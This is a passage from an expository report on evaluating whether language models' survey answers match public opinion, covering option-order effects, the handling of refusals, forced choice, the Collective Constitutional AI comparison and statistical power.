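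Larger models are usually less sensitive to option order and wording, but they are still affected. In Rupprecht and colleagues' tests, reversing the options left Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers exactly the same on 69% of questions, Llama 3.3 70B's on 50%, and Llama 3.2 1B's on none. For all but one of the models, paraphrasing the question and reversing the options together disrupted answers the most. *RBCorr* (2026) also found less label bias in larger models, and in tuned models compared with base ones. Yet Gemma 3 27B, a fairly large open model from 2025, strongly favored option 1 when judging whether one sentence follows from another.

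In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) had 13 open models, including small versions of the recent Qwen3, Ministral 3 and Gemma 4, fill in personality questionnaires as five different people. For each person, they wrote five equivalent versions each of the description, the instructions, the questionnaire items and the option labels, and tried every combination. On the main questionnaire's five-point scale, answers to two equivalent prompts differed by 0.50 to 1.05 points on average, depending on the model. In most models, the instructions and labels had more effect than the wording of the items. On some items, even the 14-billion-parameter models' answers depended more on which equivalent prompt they received than on which person they were playing.

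Open models from 2025 and 2026 are still sensitive to labels and instructions, although some of the evidence comes from personality tests instead of opinion polls. Schwager and colleagues did not vary the order of the options, and they turned reasoning off. It is less certain that newer models still give near-uniform answers to census questions, because that experiment included no models newer than GPT-4 and Llama 3. None of these studies covers the leading closed models of late 2026, so anyone evaluating those models would have to run the checks again.

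### What cancels when two models are compared

Santurkar and colleagues anticipated some of these objections and repeated their OpinionQA analysis with different instructions, then again with the options in a random order that was the same for every model. The scores changed a little, but the broad pattern held, and the base models still outscored OpenAI's tuned ones. They suggest that scores fell partly because Pew's respondents had seen the options in their natural order, which may have influenced their answers too.

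Comparing a model trained on public input with its control should largely cancel any effect of question format that the two share. Williams and colleagues provide some support for this. When they reversed the scale of World Values Survey questions, average answers shifted by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shifts did not differ systematically between persona prompting and OpinionGPT. Both use Phi-3 Mini, so the effect probably came from that underlying model. A trained model and its control usually share an underlying model too, so they may also share its format effects.

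But Santurkar and colleagues' figures show that the effects don't always cancel out. The table compares AI21 Labs' j1-grande with its tuned version, a pair that is among the closest in their study to a trained model and a control.

| | Pew's order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| j1-grande with very conservative people | 0.805 | 0.796 |
| j1-grande with very liberal people | 0.780 | 0.779 |
| Tuned version with very conservative people | 0.778 | 0.798 |
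| Tuned version with very liberal people | 0.782 | 0.771 |

In Pew's order, the original model was 0.025 closer to very conservative people than to very liberal people, and the tuned version was 0.004 closer to very liberal people, so tuning seemed to move the model left. In the random order, the original was 0.017 closer to very conservative people and the tuned version 0.027 closer, so tuning seemed to move it right. The differences are small, and one random order per question isn't enough to show which result is correct. But gains from public-input training may be just as small, and an evaluator who used only one order could easily get the direction wrong.

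The effect of option order can differ even more between less closely matched models. Randomizing the order lowered text-davinci-002's score with political moderates from 0.763 to 0.713 but raised davinci's from 0.792 to 0.800, tripling the gap between them from 0.029 to 0.087. Kamal and colleagues also found that the effect of each kind of prompt change depended strongly on the model.

Even a format effect that is identical in both models can reverse the result, because the score depends on distance from the public. Suppose half the public answers yes. Averaged over both orders, the control model says yes 70% of the time and the trained model 60%, so training has reduced the distance from 0.20 to 0.10. Now suppose that listing "yes" second lowers both figures by 20 points, to 50% and 40%. The control then matches the public exactly, and training appears to have made the model worse by 0.10.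 Listing "yes" first raises both figures by 20 points, to 90% and 80%, and training appears to help by 0.10. Calculating the gain in each order and then averaging the two gives 0. Averaging each model's answers first and then calculating the distances gives the correct gain of 0.10.

Training might also change the order bias. If the control always picks A and the trained model picks it only half the time, the trained model's answers will be more evenly spread and will probably score better, even if the public's opinions had no influence on it. The evaluator should therefore report A-bias for both models.

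### The checks to run

*When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) shows why trying a few extra wordings and then applying an ordinary significance test is not enough. Helm and Priebe asked simulated shoppers whether they would buy a product a customer had described. They wrote 50 versions of a request for sneakers, split them into two sets and tested whether the shoppers preferred one set. Both sets described the same product, so a test at the 5% level should have reported a difference about 5% of the time. Two standard tests did so more than 80% of the time in some set-ups. A given wording tended to push all the shoppers in the same direction, but the tests treated each shopper as independent evidence.

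The same problem could arise if an evaluator treated 1,498 survey questions as independent evidence when they all shared one set of instructions. For a fixed number of calls, Helm and Priebe recommend using more wordings instead of more repetitions. For nearly every model, 20 wordings repeated 5 times detected real differences much better than 5 wordings repeated 20 times. An evaluator who planned to sample each answer 100 times in one format could instead take 10 samples in each of 10 formats.

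For a trained model and its control, a reasonable set of checks would be:

1. Reverse the options on questions with an ordered scale, and use the original order for half the answers and the reversed order for the other half. This keeps the scale readable, unlike a random shuffle, which might put "a great deal" between "not too much" and "a fair amount".
2. For unordered options, use every order if there are few enough. Otherwise, rotate the list so that each option appears once in each position. Four options need only 4 rotations, compared with 24 possible orders.
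3. Repeat the test with numbers in place of letters, and convert every answer back to the option it stands for before comparing results.
4. Write several versions of the instructions and of each question, and have a person check that they mean the same thing. Some of these versions should also have reversed options, since changes can have more effect together than separately.
5. Average each model's answers over all the formats before calculating the main score. Then report the gain in each format separately, along with both models' A-bias and refusal rates.

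*QSTN* (2025), an open-source tool for giving questionnaires to language models, can reverse or shuffle options and change their labels automatically. Khan and colleagues recommend registering the plan before the experiment, which would stop an evaluator from choosing the most flattering format afterwards.

The less the change in score varies across formats, the more confidence we can have in the average. If training improves the score by 0.02 on average, and the gain stays between 0.01 and 0.03 in all ten formats, format is unlikely to be the cause. If the change ranges from −0.03 to 0.06, the same average is weak evidence that the model moved toward the public's views.

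## Refusals, neutral answers and forced choice

A language model, like a person, can decline to answer a survey question. It may write that it has no personal opinions, or it may only describe both sides. Both responses count as refusals because neither picks a substantive option. Evaluators calculate a survey score from the distribution of answers, so they have to decide how to count refusals, and that decision can change the score more than training does.

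### How a refusal enters the score

OpinionQA questions usually list "Refused" as the last option. Santurkar and colleagues left it out of the score because it has no natural place on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all". They rescaled the probabilities of the other options to sum to 1 and compared refusal rates separately. Feedback-tuned models chose "Refused" as little as 1–2% of the time, less often than base models and closer to the human rate.

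Rescaling assumes that refusals replace each answer in proportion to how often the model gave it. Suppose the control model answers yes in 60 of 100 conversations and no in 40, the same split as the public. After training, it still says yes in 60 but declines to answer in 30 of the 40 conversations where it used to say no. The rescaled share of yes answers is 60/70, or 86%, and the OpinionQA score falls from 1 to 0.74, although the model never switched from no to yes.

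Evaluators who collect written answers use other methods. *GYROval* discards refusals and unreadable output, then repeats the analysis after replacing each missing answer with the most common answer to that question. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) dropped a model from an analysis if more than 10% of its answers were missing in any experimental condition. Some evaluators add an instruction that the model must choose an answer.

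Separating refusals from technical failures also helps, as Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) do in *JudgeSense*, a benchmark for models that grade other models' output. In *GYROval*'s English test, 2,658 of 148,500 responses were unusable, but only 51 were explicit refusals. Most of the others were blank or unreadable. Pate and colleagues found that reasoning models left more answers missing than other models. They had capped the reasoning models' output at 2,000 tokens, after finding that these models often failed to respond within 1,000, so some answers may be missing because the models reached the limit before answering.

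An invented case shows how much the treatment matters. Two models hold the same opinions, and both score 0.84 on the questions they answer. One refuses 10% of the questions and the other refuses 40%. If the evaluator gives each refused question a score of 0.75, perhaps by filling in equal probabilities for all the options, the totals are

0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.831

0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.804

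The model that refuses more often scores 2.7 points lower, with no difference in opinion. Other treatments produce other gaps:

| Treatment of refused questions | Refuses 10% | Refuses 40% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.840 | 0.840 | 0 |
| Score them 0.75 | 0.831 | 0.804 | −0.027 |
| Score them 0 | 0.756 | 0.504 | −0.252 |
| Score them 1 | 0.856 | 0.904 | +0.048 |

The last two rows give the lowest and highest scores each model could have received if it had answered every question. For the second model, these are 0.504 and 0.904. The distance between the bounds always equals the refusal rate, so even a 5% refusal rate leaves a range wider than most of the gains an evaluator might hope to find. If the first model is the control and the second is the trained model, training could have changed the score by anything from −0.352 to +0.148.

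The evaluator can narrow these bounds because few questions allow a score of 0. If the worst possible answer to each refused question scored 0.33, the lower bound for the second model would rise to 0.636, but the range would still be too wide to show whether training helped.

### When training changes which questions a model answers

Leaving out the refused questions works in the invented case only because both models score 0.84 on whatever they answer. Real models tend to refuse contentious questions, and they may score differently on those. Suppose a test has 60 easy questions, on which both models score 0.90, and 40 contentious ones, on which both score 0.70. The control answers everything and scores 0.82. Training makes the other model refuse 30 of the contentious questions. Its average over the remaining 70 is

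(60 × 0.90 + 10 × 0.70) / 70 = 0.871

The evaluator would report a gain of 0.05 even though the trained model's opinions are the same as the control's, because the training changed which questions count toward the average.

Scoring both models on only the 70 questions that both answered removes the false gain, since both then score 0.871. But these are mostly easy questions. If public input had changed the model's views on the 30 contentious questions it refuses, this comparison would not show that change.

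In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked ten models value questions from the European Social Survey, repeating each question 20 times. Refusal rates ranged from 0.8% for Mistral Large to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. Newer versions did not consistently refuse more or less often than older ones. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, while GPT-5.5 refused less than half as often as GPT-5.2.

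To compare the models fairly, the researchers removed eight questions that at least one model had never answered, most of them about controversial topics or particular institutions. GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.607 to 0.581, although none of its answers had changed. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell only from 0.746 to 0.745. GPT-5.2 scored slightly below Mistral Medium 3.5 at high reasoning effort on the full set (0.609 against 0.614) but slightly above it on the remaining questions (0.591 against 0.584).

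Refusals can also depend on what else is in the prompt. Pate and colleagues repeated, on ten language models, four experiments in which political scientists had given people different information about a policy and asked for their views. Only three of the ten models answered often enough to be included in all four. In one experiment, three of the models answered or refused depending on whether the prompt asked them to justify their opinion, to justify a party affiliation, or neither. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), a study of the 2024 US presidential election, found that Claude 3 Haiku declined to predict opinions of Kamala Harris but not of Donald Trump, so an average of its predictions would cover only opinions of Trump.

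### Questions that some models never answer

The most systematic recent evidence comes from August 2026. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten questions from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. They used 30 versions of the instructions, made by combining three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being". For each model and question, they calculated

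noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across prompts) / spread between models

A ratio above 1 means that the method adds more variation than there is between the models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 (42%) of the 117 model-question pairs for which it could be calculated.

The three missing pairs were refusals. Llama 3.1 8B declined the questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 versions, and AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic, declined the question on national pride in all 30. Recording these refusals as zero variation would rank them among the most reliable results in the study, so Nguyen and Ahmad left the ratio undefined. They also could not place either model on the survey's map of world cultures, which requires an answer to every question. As an illustration, they filled in AceGPT-7B's missing answer with the middle of the scale. This put the model near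 countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Arab country nearby, but they don't endorse that result.

The questions that best distinguish one culture from another are often the ones that safety training teaches a model to avoid. Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that researchers who put such questions to safety-tuned models should expect "refusal, not a random subset of missing data". But they counted any response without a readable answer as a refusal, so the study can't show how many of these models deliberately declined.

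Rewording a question to avoid refusals may not help. AceGPT-7B had refused to answer a question on how important God is, so the researchers first asked about "the role of God". That version was the least reliable of the ten questions, with the highest median ratio, 1.45. When they restored the survey's own wording, the median fell to 0.95, and abortion became the least reliable question. A question that every model answers can also be unstable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always answered the question on homosexuality, but in 25 of 29 prompt versions its answer differed from its answer to the first version.

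Someone evaluating public-input training could adapt the ratio by replacing the spread between models with the difference between the trained model and its control. That difference will usually be smaller than the spread among a dozen companies' models, so even more questions would probably fail the test.

### First tokens that disagree with the written answer

The log-probability readout can hide refusals altogether, because it rescales the option letters' probabilities even when the model is about to write "As an AI, I don't have opinions". The refusal rate of 1–2% in the original OpinionQA paper counts only the probability of the letter for "Refused", not written refusals like this.

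Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the option letter with the highest first-token probability disagrees with the answer the model goes on to write. They gave six open models a selection of 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues, with the options in ten different orders. To read the written answers, they trained a classifier on responses they had labeled by hand, and it was right 99% of the time.

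The smallest Llama 2 chat model, with 7 billion parameters, wrote something different from its first-token answer 66.2% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals explained much but not all of the mismatch. The smallest model's refusal rate reached 51.4%, while the largest refused less than 10% of the time. These refusal rates are far above those in the OpinionQA paper, partly because Wang and colleagues counted written refusals and partly because they tested different models.

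Stricter instructions reduced the mismatch between first-token and written answers for five of the six models, but showing an example often made it worse. When the prompt included a sample question with "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's first-token answer was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread much more evenly. An evaluator who read only the first token would have measured the model's tendency to copy the example.

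A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers also changed less when the prompt changed. The two methods agreed for only one of the models tested, from the Mistral family, and that was the only model for which they were about equally stable. These models are old and mostly small, and the mismatch shrank with size, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current models' written answers would differ from their first-token answers. The problem still matters for training, because if a model learns from public input to open with a sentence of context, its first-token distribution will shift even if it goes on to choose the same option.

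### What forcing a choice does

The obvious remedy is to tell the model it has to choose. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, studied this practice using the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents can agree or disagree, strongly or not, but cannot give a neutral answer. Of 12 earlier papers that gave the test to language models, 10 used a prompt meant to force an answer.

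Röttger and colleagues first asked ten models without forcing them to choose an answer. Neither version of GPT-4 gave a single usable answer, and the two versions of GPT-3.5 gave one between them. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, answered 75.8% of the statements. The researchers then read 100 of the unusable responses. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. It argued both sides in 63, argued for one side in 22, and flatly refused in only 6.

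Researchers tried four prompts meant to force an answer, ranging from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model didn't comply. The effect depended heavily on the model. Mistral 7B v0.1 always complied, GPT-4 almost never did, and the Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt added threats. Although forcing prompts are meant to reduce missing answers, the same prompt could therefore leave a trained model and its control with very different numbers of them.

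Models' forced answers also often differed from what they wrote in a more natural setting. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to give their opinion of each statement in a format such as a blog post. The prompt still told the models to take a clear stance, so the comparison tests the effect of the multiple-choice format more than the effect of forcing. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in multiple-choice form but mostly disagreed in writing. Mistral 7B did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement, which suggests that the multiple-choice format made the models more inclined to agree.

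Later work has not settled how general this is. According to *GYROval*'s literature review, Moore and colleagues found models fairly consistent between multiple-choice and open-ended questions, while Kabir and colleagues found that cultural leanings grew stronger when the fixed options were removed. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), which used the same political test, defends forced choice as a consistent way to compare many models, even though it loses nuance. The paper also cites evidence that models lean in the same political direction across questionnaires. That defense is reasonable for ranking models from left to right, but weaker for a representativeness score, which depends on the exact share of each answer.

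How often a model refuses also depends on the choices it is given. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 19.5% of the time on Wightman and colleagues' questions, which include how much it trusts the United Nations and where it stands between left and right. In *GYROval*, it had to choose between two reasonable courses of action in everyday situations, and it gave usable answers to all 225 items. Such scenarios may elicit answers more easily than threats do, but no pollster has asked the public the same questions, so a representativeness score would require a new survey.

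### Neutral options

Some surveys offer a neutral option, and a model that picks it has answered the question. Its score then depends on where the evaluator places that option on the scale. Santurkar and colleagues put "neither good nor bad" halfway between "very good" and "very bad". If everyone in the public picks one of the two extremes, a model that always picks "neither" is half the maximum distance from each person, so it scores 0.5 however the public divides. A model that always picks one extreme scores 0.8 if 80% of the public agrees with it, but on an evenly divided question it scores 0.5, the same as the neutral model.

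Neutral answers can score much higher on a long scale. Wightman and colleagues measured how far each model's most common answer was from each person's answer. This measure favors the median answer, which is often near the middle of the scale. The two models that tended to answer at the midpoint, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, scored highest of the ten. Training that made a model more cautious could therefore raise this kind of score without teaching the model anything about the public. An evaluator can check for this by scoring an answerer that always picks the midpoint, just as they would score a uniform one.

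### Missing data or what the public wanted

A model's refusal to answer a survey question may be missing data about its opinions, or it may be the behavior the public asked for. Refusal is one proposed explanation for the OpinionQA results of the model trained on a public constitution, so the interpretation affects how much those results count against the model.

One can argue for treating refusals as missing data because a model can decline a survey question and still favor one side elsewhere. In tests by Röttger and colleagues, GPT-3.5 gave almost no usable answers when asked directly, but took a clear position on most statements when told to write an opinion piece. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft a speech could be influenced by a slant that never appears in its survey answers. An evaluator who wants to measure that slant can use the bounds to see how much of it the refusals could be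 hiding.

A person who asks a chatbot about abortion and gets a fair account of both positions has received an answer. Röttger and colleagues consider neutrality a valid position, although their test counted it as invalid. Most of the unusable responses they read argued both sides, which is close to the Overton pluralism that some developers aim for. If members of the public asked for that balance, giving low scores to responses counted as refusals would penalize the model for following their instructions.

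But a refusal isn't always even-handed. Of the responses Röttger and colleagues read, 22 argued for only one side. A model that declines questions about Harris but answers the same questions about Trump also treats the candidates unequally. Other refusals are unhelpful. The smallest Llama 2 model refused every question in the "moral scenarios" part of a standard knowledge test, even though each question has a correct answer.

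The evaluator can examine the refusals to find out which interpretation fits. They can sort a sample from both models into balanced replies, one-sided replies, bare refusals and technical failures. They can also ask matched questions about opposing parties or candidates and compare how often each model declines. If public-input training increased balanced replies on the topics where participants had asked for balance, the extra refusals are evidence that it worked. An increase in bare refusals on every topic probably means the model has just become more cautious.

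Neither result shows whether the model's opinions moved toward the public's. To measure that, the evaluator needs to compare the two models on the questions both answered, and report the refusal rates and bounds beside the score. The evaluator can also report a forced-choice score separately, since it measures what the model does when a user overrides its usual behavior. It should not replace the unforced score, particularly if the public asked the model not to take sides.

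## Comparing a model trained on a public constitution with its control

Collective Constitutional AI is the clearest test so far of whether a survey score can detect public input, because it compared two models that differed only in their constitutions. Anthropic ran the experiment in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organization that works to give the public a say over AI. The model trained on the public's constitution matched American opinion slightly less well than its control, but it showed less social bias.

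### How votes became principles

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the country in age, gender, income and region, though its tools could not track race. Huang and colleagues admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had produced unusable statements. The participants therefore probably followed AI more closely than Pew's respondents do. Huang and colleagues expected the filter to introduce little bias because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by then, but many people have heard of ChatGPT without reading about it or discussing it.

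Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 example statements. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. CIP then cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that a constitution could not meet, such as keeping the AI up to date with current events.

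Polis also sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers ranked each statement s by its group-aware consensus (GAC), which multiplies the levels of agreement in the groups:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

Each factor is the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees with the statement. Multiplying the factors stops the larger group from outvoting the smaller one. Before the researchers removed invalid participants, group A had 708 members and group B had 386. If 98% of group A and 40% of group B agree with a statement, about 78% of all participants agree, but the GAC is only 0.98 × 0.40 = 0.39. A statement that 86% of each group supports has a GAC of 0.74.

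Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-ranked public statements until they also had 95. This put the cutoff at 0.723, which admitted fewer than half of the statements. Merging similar statements left 75 principles.

This rule kept out statements that divided the participants. Among them were a statement that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The constitution contained neither statement and no vote counts, so the model could not learn from it how Americans divide over that choice. The researchers mention that they could instead have kept every statement and used the more widely supported ones more often in training. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose marking each provision as settled, contested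 or underdetermined, so that lasting disagreement stays in the document. They tested their process in a simulation but did not train a model on the result.

Participants in the 2023 experiment mostly agreed with each other. On the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart, or about 87% to 13% if nobody passed. Their votes therefore contained little disagreement, which is what a model gets a higher survey score for reproducing.

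### What the control holds constant

The researchers trained two models the size of Claude Instant, a small Anthropic model of the time. Both had the same pre-training data, human feedback on helpfulness, training settings, number of steps, random seeds and prompts. One learned from the 75 public principles, while the control learned from the 58 principles Anthropic used for Claude, some of which came from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

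Both models had the same amount of tuning, so the mere fact of tuning can't explain a difference in their survey answers. But the two constitutions differ in more than who wrote them. Over half of the public principles encourage a good trait, such as friendliness, while Anthropic's more often discourage a bad one. Anthropic's constitution also repeats ideas, with "harmless" appearing six times, while the researchers merged repeated ideas in the public version. Any of these differences could affect the models' answers. To find out how much the public's ideas matter, an evaluator could train a third model on Anthropic's ideas, rewritten to match the style and length of the public constitution.

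Two features of the experiment probably made the difference between the models smaller. The constitutions shared about half of their concepts, so only part of the public input was new. The researchers also trained both models on the same prompts. In an October 2023 post, Huang and colleagues called this "likely a mistake", because some public principles may not have applied to those prompts. For example, a principle about people with disabilities can have little effect on a model if none of the prompts are about disability.

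### Lower scores with every group

Huang and colleagues used OpinionQA to compare both models with five ideological groups of Americans, from very conservative to very liberal. Both models were closer to liberals than to conservatives, and the public constitution did not measurably change that. But the public model scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower than the control for every group.

Each of the five scores compares the same set of model answers with a different group's answers, and the groups agree on many questions, so the scores are not five independent confirmations. If training made the model's answers more lopsided, for instance, all five scores would probably fall together.

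The equal drop across political groups suggests that the public constitution changed how the model answers, perhaps by making it more certain or more reluctant, without moving it left or right. A change in political opinions tends to affect the groups unequally. When Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on left-leaning answers to economics questions, its score with the whole public fell from 0.688 to 0.669, about as much as in the Anthropic experiment, but it fell by 0.034 with Republicans and only 0.008 with Democrats.

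Graham and colleagues trained another copy on a balanced set of economics answers, and its score with the public rose to 0.708. A modest amount of fine-tuning can therefore shift the score by 0.02 in either direction.

The researchers also tested Claude Instant 1.2, Anthropic's released model. It was from the same family as the control and was trained on Anthropic's constitution, but it had extra features for use in products. In their post, Huang and colleagues reported that it also generally scored lower than the control. So a model can score below the control without any public input, and the public constitution may not be the main reason for the public model's lower scores. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers did not hold the rest of the training constant.

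### Whether refusals explain the drop

Huang and colleagues believe the score fell because the public model more often declined to answer, usually responding that it preferred not to give subjective opinions. They attribute this to the public's principles on impartiality. One of these principles favors the response that "most closely adheres to facts rather than opinion", and a model that follows it might well avoid a question about abortion.

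Yet the control had an even more direct reason to refuse, because Anthropic's constitution favors the response "least likely to imply that you have preferences, feelings, opinions, or religious beliefs". In the published examples, most of the refusals came from the control. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it replied that it had no view on controversial claims, while the public model explained the evidence that the landings happened. The control also declined to say whether dogfights to the death should be banned, and the public model answered yes.

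The researchers argue that these results are consistent, because a model trained to be objective should answer questions of fact and stay out of politics. That is plausible, but none of the 11 published examples is a political question on which Americans are closely divided. One is about legalizing murder, which nearly everyone opposes. The examples therefore can't show that the public model was more likely than the control to avoid answering OpinionQA's questions. The paper and its appendix don't include refusal rates for either model.

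Even if the public model refused more often, its score would not necessarily be lower. In the original method, Santurkar and colleagues left refusals out of the score. Huang and colleagues don't explain how they turned a written refusal into a score, and the possible treatments would affect the result very differently.

Suppose the control scores 0.70, about what OpenAI's tuned models scored in 2023. If a refusal counts as a complete mismatch, three or four extra refusals per 100 questions would lower the score by 0.02 to 0.03, and that drop would come almost entirely from the scoring rule. If the evaluator instead replaces each refusal with equal probabilities for all options, extra refusals would probably raise the score, because uniform answers tend to score well above 0.70.

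If the evaluator excludes refusals, they can lower the score only indirectly, by changing which questions count or by distorting the shares of the remaining answers. With the log-probability readout, a model about to refuse assigns little probability to the option letters, and rescaling those small probabilities could also produce a lopsided distribution.

Refusals may still explain the gap. An evaluator could test this using each model's refusal rate, the total probability it gave to the option letters, and both models' scores on only the questions that both answered. If the gap disappeared on those questions, refusals would be the likely cause. If it remained, the evaluator could check whether the public model had become more certain by comparing it with a flattened copy of itself.

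### Lower bias on all nine dimensions

The two models also took the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. The public model had a lower bias score than the control on all nine dimensions, with the widest gaps for disability and physical appearance. The public constitution, unlike Anthropic's, has a principle about being accessible to people with disabilities, so at least the disability result fits the public's input.

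If the models were equally biased and the nine results were independent, the public model would come out ahead on all nine only once in 512 experiments. The results aren't fully independent, because one general habit, such as reluctance to choose an answer, could affect every dimension. When a BBQ question doesn't say which of two people did something, the unbiased response is that nobody can tell. A model that is more reluctant to choose would therefore score better on BBQ, but it could score lower on OpinionQA. The researchers did not test this, but it would explain both results without any change in the model's opinions.

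In other respects the models were nearly the same. They answered 72.3% and 72.4% of questions correctly on a test of general knowledge, and 85.6% and 85.2% on school mathematics. Human raters found them equally helpful but judged the control slightly more harmless. The difference was 22 points on the Elo scale, which turns wins in head-to-head comparisons into a rating, and means that the control would win about 53 comparisons in 100. Huang and colleagues describe the difference as only just statistically significant.

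In a policy memo from December 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that the model trained on the public constitution was less biased than the control and equally capable, but they left out the OpinionQA results. They may have thought these uninformative, since their October post had said that only the difference in bias was clear. But a policymaker who read only the memo would not learn that the control had scored slightly better on the one test based on public opinion.

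### How small a difference the test could detect

The paper has no error bars for OpinionQA, so readers have to estimate for themselves whether a drop of 0.02 to 0.03 is larger than chance. The calculation starts with one number per question: the trained model's score minus the control's. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one, is then

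SE = 0.15 / √1,498 ≈ 0.004

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired method over comparing two separate averages. Some questions are hard for both models and others are easy for both. Subtracting the scores question by question removes that shared variation. If each model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.20 and the two sets had a correlation of 0.72, the differences would have the assumed spread of 0.15. Treating the two averages as unrelated would nearly double the standard error, to 0.007, for the same answers.

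An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.8 standard errors, using the usual 5% test. Here that is about 0.011. Turned around, the formula gives the number of questions needed to detect a difference δ:

n = (2.8 × 0.15 / δ)²

Detecting a difference of 0.02 takes 441 questions, and detecting a difference of 0.01 takes 1,764, slightly more than OpinionQA has. By the same calculation, the public model's drop is five to eight standard errors from zero, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were selected.

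The calculation assumes that the questions are the only source of chance, which is too generous. Changes of format can affect the two models differently. When Santurkar and colleagues randomized the order of the options, the gap between AI21 Labs' j1-grande and its tuned version changed by 0.029 for very conservative people. Suppose that the gap between a trained model and its control typically varies by 0.02 from one prompt template to another. With a single template, the standard error becomes

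√(0.004² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.020

More questions would barely help, because every question shares the same template. Averaging over ten templates divides the format part by √10:

√(0.004² + 0.02²/10) ≈ 0.007

With one template, a 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.04 on either side of the result, so a drop of 0.02 to 0.03 could be due to the template's format alone. With ten templates, the interval would extend about 0.015 on either side, and the same drop would fall outside it. It is unknown whether the Anthropic result would hold with other templates.

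### Polls and training runs

The questions aren't independent of each other either. They come from 15 polls with 67 to 139 questions each, and Pew often asks the same question about a list of items, such as how much money, exercise and so on affect a person's happiness. If training changes the model's answer about one item, it will probably change the others too. The evaluator can allow for this with Miller's clustered standard error, which can be written as

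SE = (1/n) √( Σ_c (Σ_i (d_ic − d̄))² )

Here d_ic is the difference between the models on question i of poll c, and d̄ is the average difference. The inner sum adds up the deviations from d̄ across a poll's questions. If the deviations all have the same sign, the sum is large and so is the standard error, whereas independent deviations mostly cancel out.

When Miller applied this correction to Anthropic models, the standard error rose by 10% on one reading test and tripled on another. OpinionQA has about 100 questions per poll, so even a correlation of 0.02 between differences on questions in the same poll would multiply the standard error by √(1 + 99 × 0.02), or about 1.7. A correlation of 0.08 would triple it. Fifteen polls are also too few to estimate the correction reliably, so the resulting interval is itself uncertain.

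Training adds another source of chance. Training the same model twice on the same data, but with different random seeds, produces two slightly different models. Huang and colleagues used the same seeds for both of their models, but this doesn't remove the problem, because the seeds no longer have the same effect once the two constitutions lead to different choices between responses. An evaluator can measure this variation only by repeating the training.

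*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) compares models trained on harmful medical advice with a control trained on correct advice, measuring how often each gave the response Kaplan counted as aligned. Two runs with the same data scored 1.2 and 2.3 points below the control, and two runs with a stronger version scored 12.1 and 12.4 points below. The runs in each pair agreed within their margins of error. Kaplan's scale isn't a representativeness score, so the figures don't carry over directly, but a one-point gap between runs would matter a great deal when the effect being tested is only 2 or 3 points.

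The table combines these sources of error, assuming a correlation of 0.02 within polls and a standard deviation of 0.01 between training runs of the same model. Each row includes the errors from the rows above, except where ten templates replace one or five training runs replace one.

| What the estimate allows for | Standard error | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, treated as independent | 0.004 | 0.011 |
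| Format, with one template | 0.020 | 0.057 |
| Format, with ten templates | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Clustering within polls | 0.009 | 0.026 |
| Training, with one run per model | 0.017 | 0.047 |
| Training, with five runs per model | 0.011 | 0.031 |

Under these rough assumptions, going from one template to ten improves the test more than any other change, and it requires only more calls to the model. Extra training runs are expensive, but without them the evaluator could miss an effect of 0.04. Even with the last design, the evaluator would have trouble detecting an effect of 0.02 to 0.03, the size found in the Anthropic experiment.

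The sources of error that matter depend on the claim. If an evaluator claims only that these two models differ on these 1,498 questions, format matters, but clustering and variation between training runs do not. To claim that this constitution lowers the score, the evaluator needs several training runs. To claim that public constitutions in general lower it, they would also need more than one constitution. They could split the participants at random into two halves, write a constitution from each half's votes and train a set of models on each constitution. If the two sets differed as much from each other as from the control, the result would depend too heavily on which 500 people took part.

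### What "no measurable change" can rule out

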